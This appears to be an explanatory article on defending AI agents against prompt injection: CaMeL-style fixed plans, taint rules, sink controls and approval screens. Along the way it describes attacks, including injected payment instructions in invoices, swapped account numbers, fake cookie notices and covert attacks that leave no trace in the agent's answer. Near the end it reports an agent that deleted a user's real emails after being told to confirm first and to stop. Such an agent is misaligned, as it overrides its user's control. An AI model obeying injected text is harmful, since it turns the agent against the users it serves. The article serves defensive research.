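1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but no outside material. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which fixes the tools to call, their order and any conditions.
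2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside material. It has no tools and can only extract the information the plan asks for, such as the amount on an invoice.
3. The interpreter stores each extracted value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs and their tags against security rules, then allows or blocks the call.

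Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay the balance. The plan is to read the invoice and summarize it. Even if the quarantined model follows the instruction, it can only return text, and the plan has no payment step. The agent therefore makes no payment, however well the instruction fits the task.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that a fixed plan protects only the choice of actions. An attacker can still influence the values that go into them, such as the account number for a payment the user requested. CaMeL relies on its tags and rules to prevent this, so the protection is only as good as the rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give this example of a strict one:

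AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

A strict rule, applied at every point in every possible run, lets the agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop a payment to a false account number on an invoice, but it would also block payment of any genuine invoice if the agent had to read the amount from it. Looser rules let more through. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted tag. The message still passes because the rule checks only the subject and body.

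Attackers can also exploit choices within the plan. An agent that operates a web browser may need a plan with branches, such as one that closes a cookie notice if it appears. Foerster and colleagues show that a fake notice can trigger such a branch and send the agent to a malicious site. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that attacks like this succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against one with a fixed plan. When they also limited the inputs and destinations each branch could use, no attack succeeded, and utility without attacks was 97%.

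### Sources and sinks

According to OpenAI, an attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email it will read. A sink is an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. An email assistant has to read email, so most of the protection has to be applied to the sinks.

ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. According to OpenAI, training makes the model refuse most known attacks of this kind, and Safe Url is for the rest. OpenAI also advises developers to give an agent the same controls they would give a person in that job. For example, a company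 that expects customers to deceive its staff can cap the refunds that staff may issue.

The table applies both approaches to the invoice example. The outcomes are what the designs imply, not test results.

| User's request | Attack in the invoice | Fixed plan with rules on values | Confirmation before risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the invoice | A request to pay the balance | Stopped, because the plan has no payment step | Stopped if the user declines |
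| Pay $500 to the supplier's saved account | A different account number | Stopped, because the plan takes the account from the user's records | Stopped if the user notices the account |
| Pay the invoice | A different account number | Stopped only by a rule that would also stop many genuine payments | Stopped if the user notices the account |
| Summarize the invoice | A false total | Gets through | Gets through |

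Neither the agent nor the user notices the false total because the agent does only what the user asked and sends the result only to the user. The harm comes later, if the user relies on the total.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL vary widely. *ConfGuard* (2026) cites a completion rate of 77% on AgentDojo. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. In *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80% of tasks with no defense and 30% with CaMeL, which used nearly five times as many tokens.

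Part of the gap may come from how researchers set up the tests. CaMeL's planner has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs to know the format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that CaMeL's developers added this information for their own evaluation, and a test without it would make the system look worse.

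The attack success rate can also be low because the agent does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL stopped the attack but the agent didn't finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. It often ended by returning the retrieved text instead of an answer.

Other tasks are hard to plan in advance, even with good tool descriptions. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. Every task in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, requires this, which is why CaMeL's utility dropped so severely there. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

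The protection may not extend to every kind of agent either. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that work through a command shell and found no clear reduction in attack success, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

A less rigid design may avoid much of the loss of utility. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent hands each tool call to a separate worker and gets back only values in a specified format. It never sees the outside text, but it can still change its plan as results arrive. On AgentDojo, 2.19% of attacks succeeded with this isolation alone, and 0.78% with additional checks. With the checks, utility without attacks was 64.4%, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. A false total in the right format could presumably still reach the main agent.

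### Attacks that leave no trace in the answer

If an injected action goes through, the user's next chance to notice is the agent's final answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) divides successful attacks into overt ones, where the answer reveals the injected action or its effects, and covert ones, where it reveals neither.

The study tested four older models on 949 AgentDojo cases, using the benchmark's standard attack and a new one designed to stay hidden. The table shows the results without defenses, as shares of all attempts.

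| Model | Standard attack: all successes | Standard attack: covert | Hidden attack: all successes | Hidden attack: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |

Between half and five-sixths of the standard attack's successes left no trace in the answer. The hidden attack produced more of these covert successes on every model. On three of the four models, this was only because it succeeded more often, and a smaller share of its successes were covert.

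A defense can reduce successful attacks but leave mostly covert ones. With Jia and colleagues' task checker, the standard attack still succeeded against Qwen3-235B in 11.1% of attempts, including 10.1% of all attempts in which it succeeded covertly.

Lee and colleagues found that the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent that carries out an injected instruction and then finishes the user's task will therefore often mention only the user's task. A log kept by the tools would be a more reliable record than the agent's summary.

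A user may not notice even an overt success. A language model judged the answers and counted a success as overt if, for example, the answer included an account number the user had not given. A user who doesn't know the supplier's real account number would see nothing wrong.

### The user as a second reader

Asking for confirmation lets the user stop an action before it happens. But the user can also miss an error that fits its context, as people do with the Moses illusion.

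Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 20.0% when a reminder accompanied each response and 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work. These comparisons are loose because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. Every task also contained an attack, so the alerts may only have made people more suspicious. The researchers attribute the missed attacks to "task-focused tunneling", in which people concentrate so hard on finishing the task that they have no attention left for risks.

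In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. No attacker was involved. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the extra ones and allowed 94% of the required ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8.

Across the three permission systems in the study, when people were asked to approve extra actions, they approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 84% to 100% of the time. They approved a public post saying that the user was traveling 21% to 48% of the time. The call fits the trip better, but it is also less risky, and some people may have wanted the agent to make it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fit.

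### What an approval screen has to show

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

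Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, which offered increasing amounts of help. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The last two columns are calculated from the approval rates, counting each refusal as an alarm.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
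| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| The user's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

People with more information were better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and more inclined to refuse. Most of the improvement came from having the facts at all. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. People may do worse in real use, where attacks are rare and approving becomes a habit.

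The most detailed screen shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It then gives the combined effect in plain language: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. Each claim links to the recorded steps behind it, so the user can check it.

This screen highlights the feature that separates the wrong item from the right one, as did the hint that helped people notice the wrong name in Kamas and colleagues' experiment. Software can do this every time, without knowing the error in advance. For instance, before a payment it could show the new account number next to the one the user paid last time.

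With each of the two fullest screens, people still approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues also used their record of where files came from to block actions automatically. With a small Llama model, this cut unsafe outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 in 120 runs without attacks.

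The timing of the confirmation request may matter too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work partway through a task instead of at the end.

### What the user can settle in advance

Since attacks succeed more often when the user leaves the action open, as Ma and colleagues found, users can reduce the risk by naming the action, the recipient and the limits in their request. These invented requests show the difference:

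- **Open action:** Deal with the supplier's email.
- **Open details:** Pay the supplier's invoice.
- **Specified:** Pay this invoice, up to $500, to the account saved in my contacts. If the invoice gives a different account, don't pay it, and tell me.

A specific request gives a CaMeL-style planner a trusted source for the account number and gives an ordinary agent a fact that contradicts the false one. If the task is to summarize an invoice, the user could ask the agent to compare the total with the original order and report any difference.

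However, an agent can ignore what the user wrote. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. It is safer to set limits in software that the agent can't override, such as a payment cap at the bank, a list of approved recipients, or read-only access when the agent only has to summarize.

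Rules set in advance help only if they allow or block an action without asking the user again. In one condition of Yan's study, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the agent proposed an action. They then approved 133 of the 199 extra actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer extra actions than people who had to approve everything, although Yan assigned some later recruits to this condition without randomization. A rule never to pay an unsaved account would block the payment even when the invoice looks convincing, but the user would have to save each new supplier's account before the agent could pay it.
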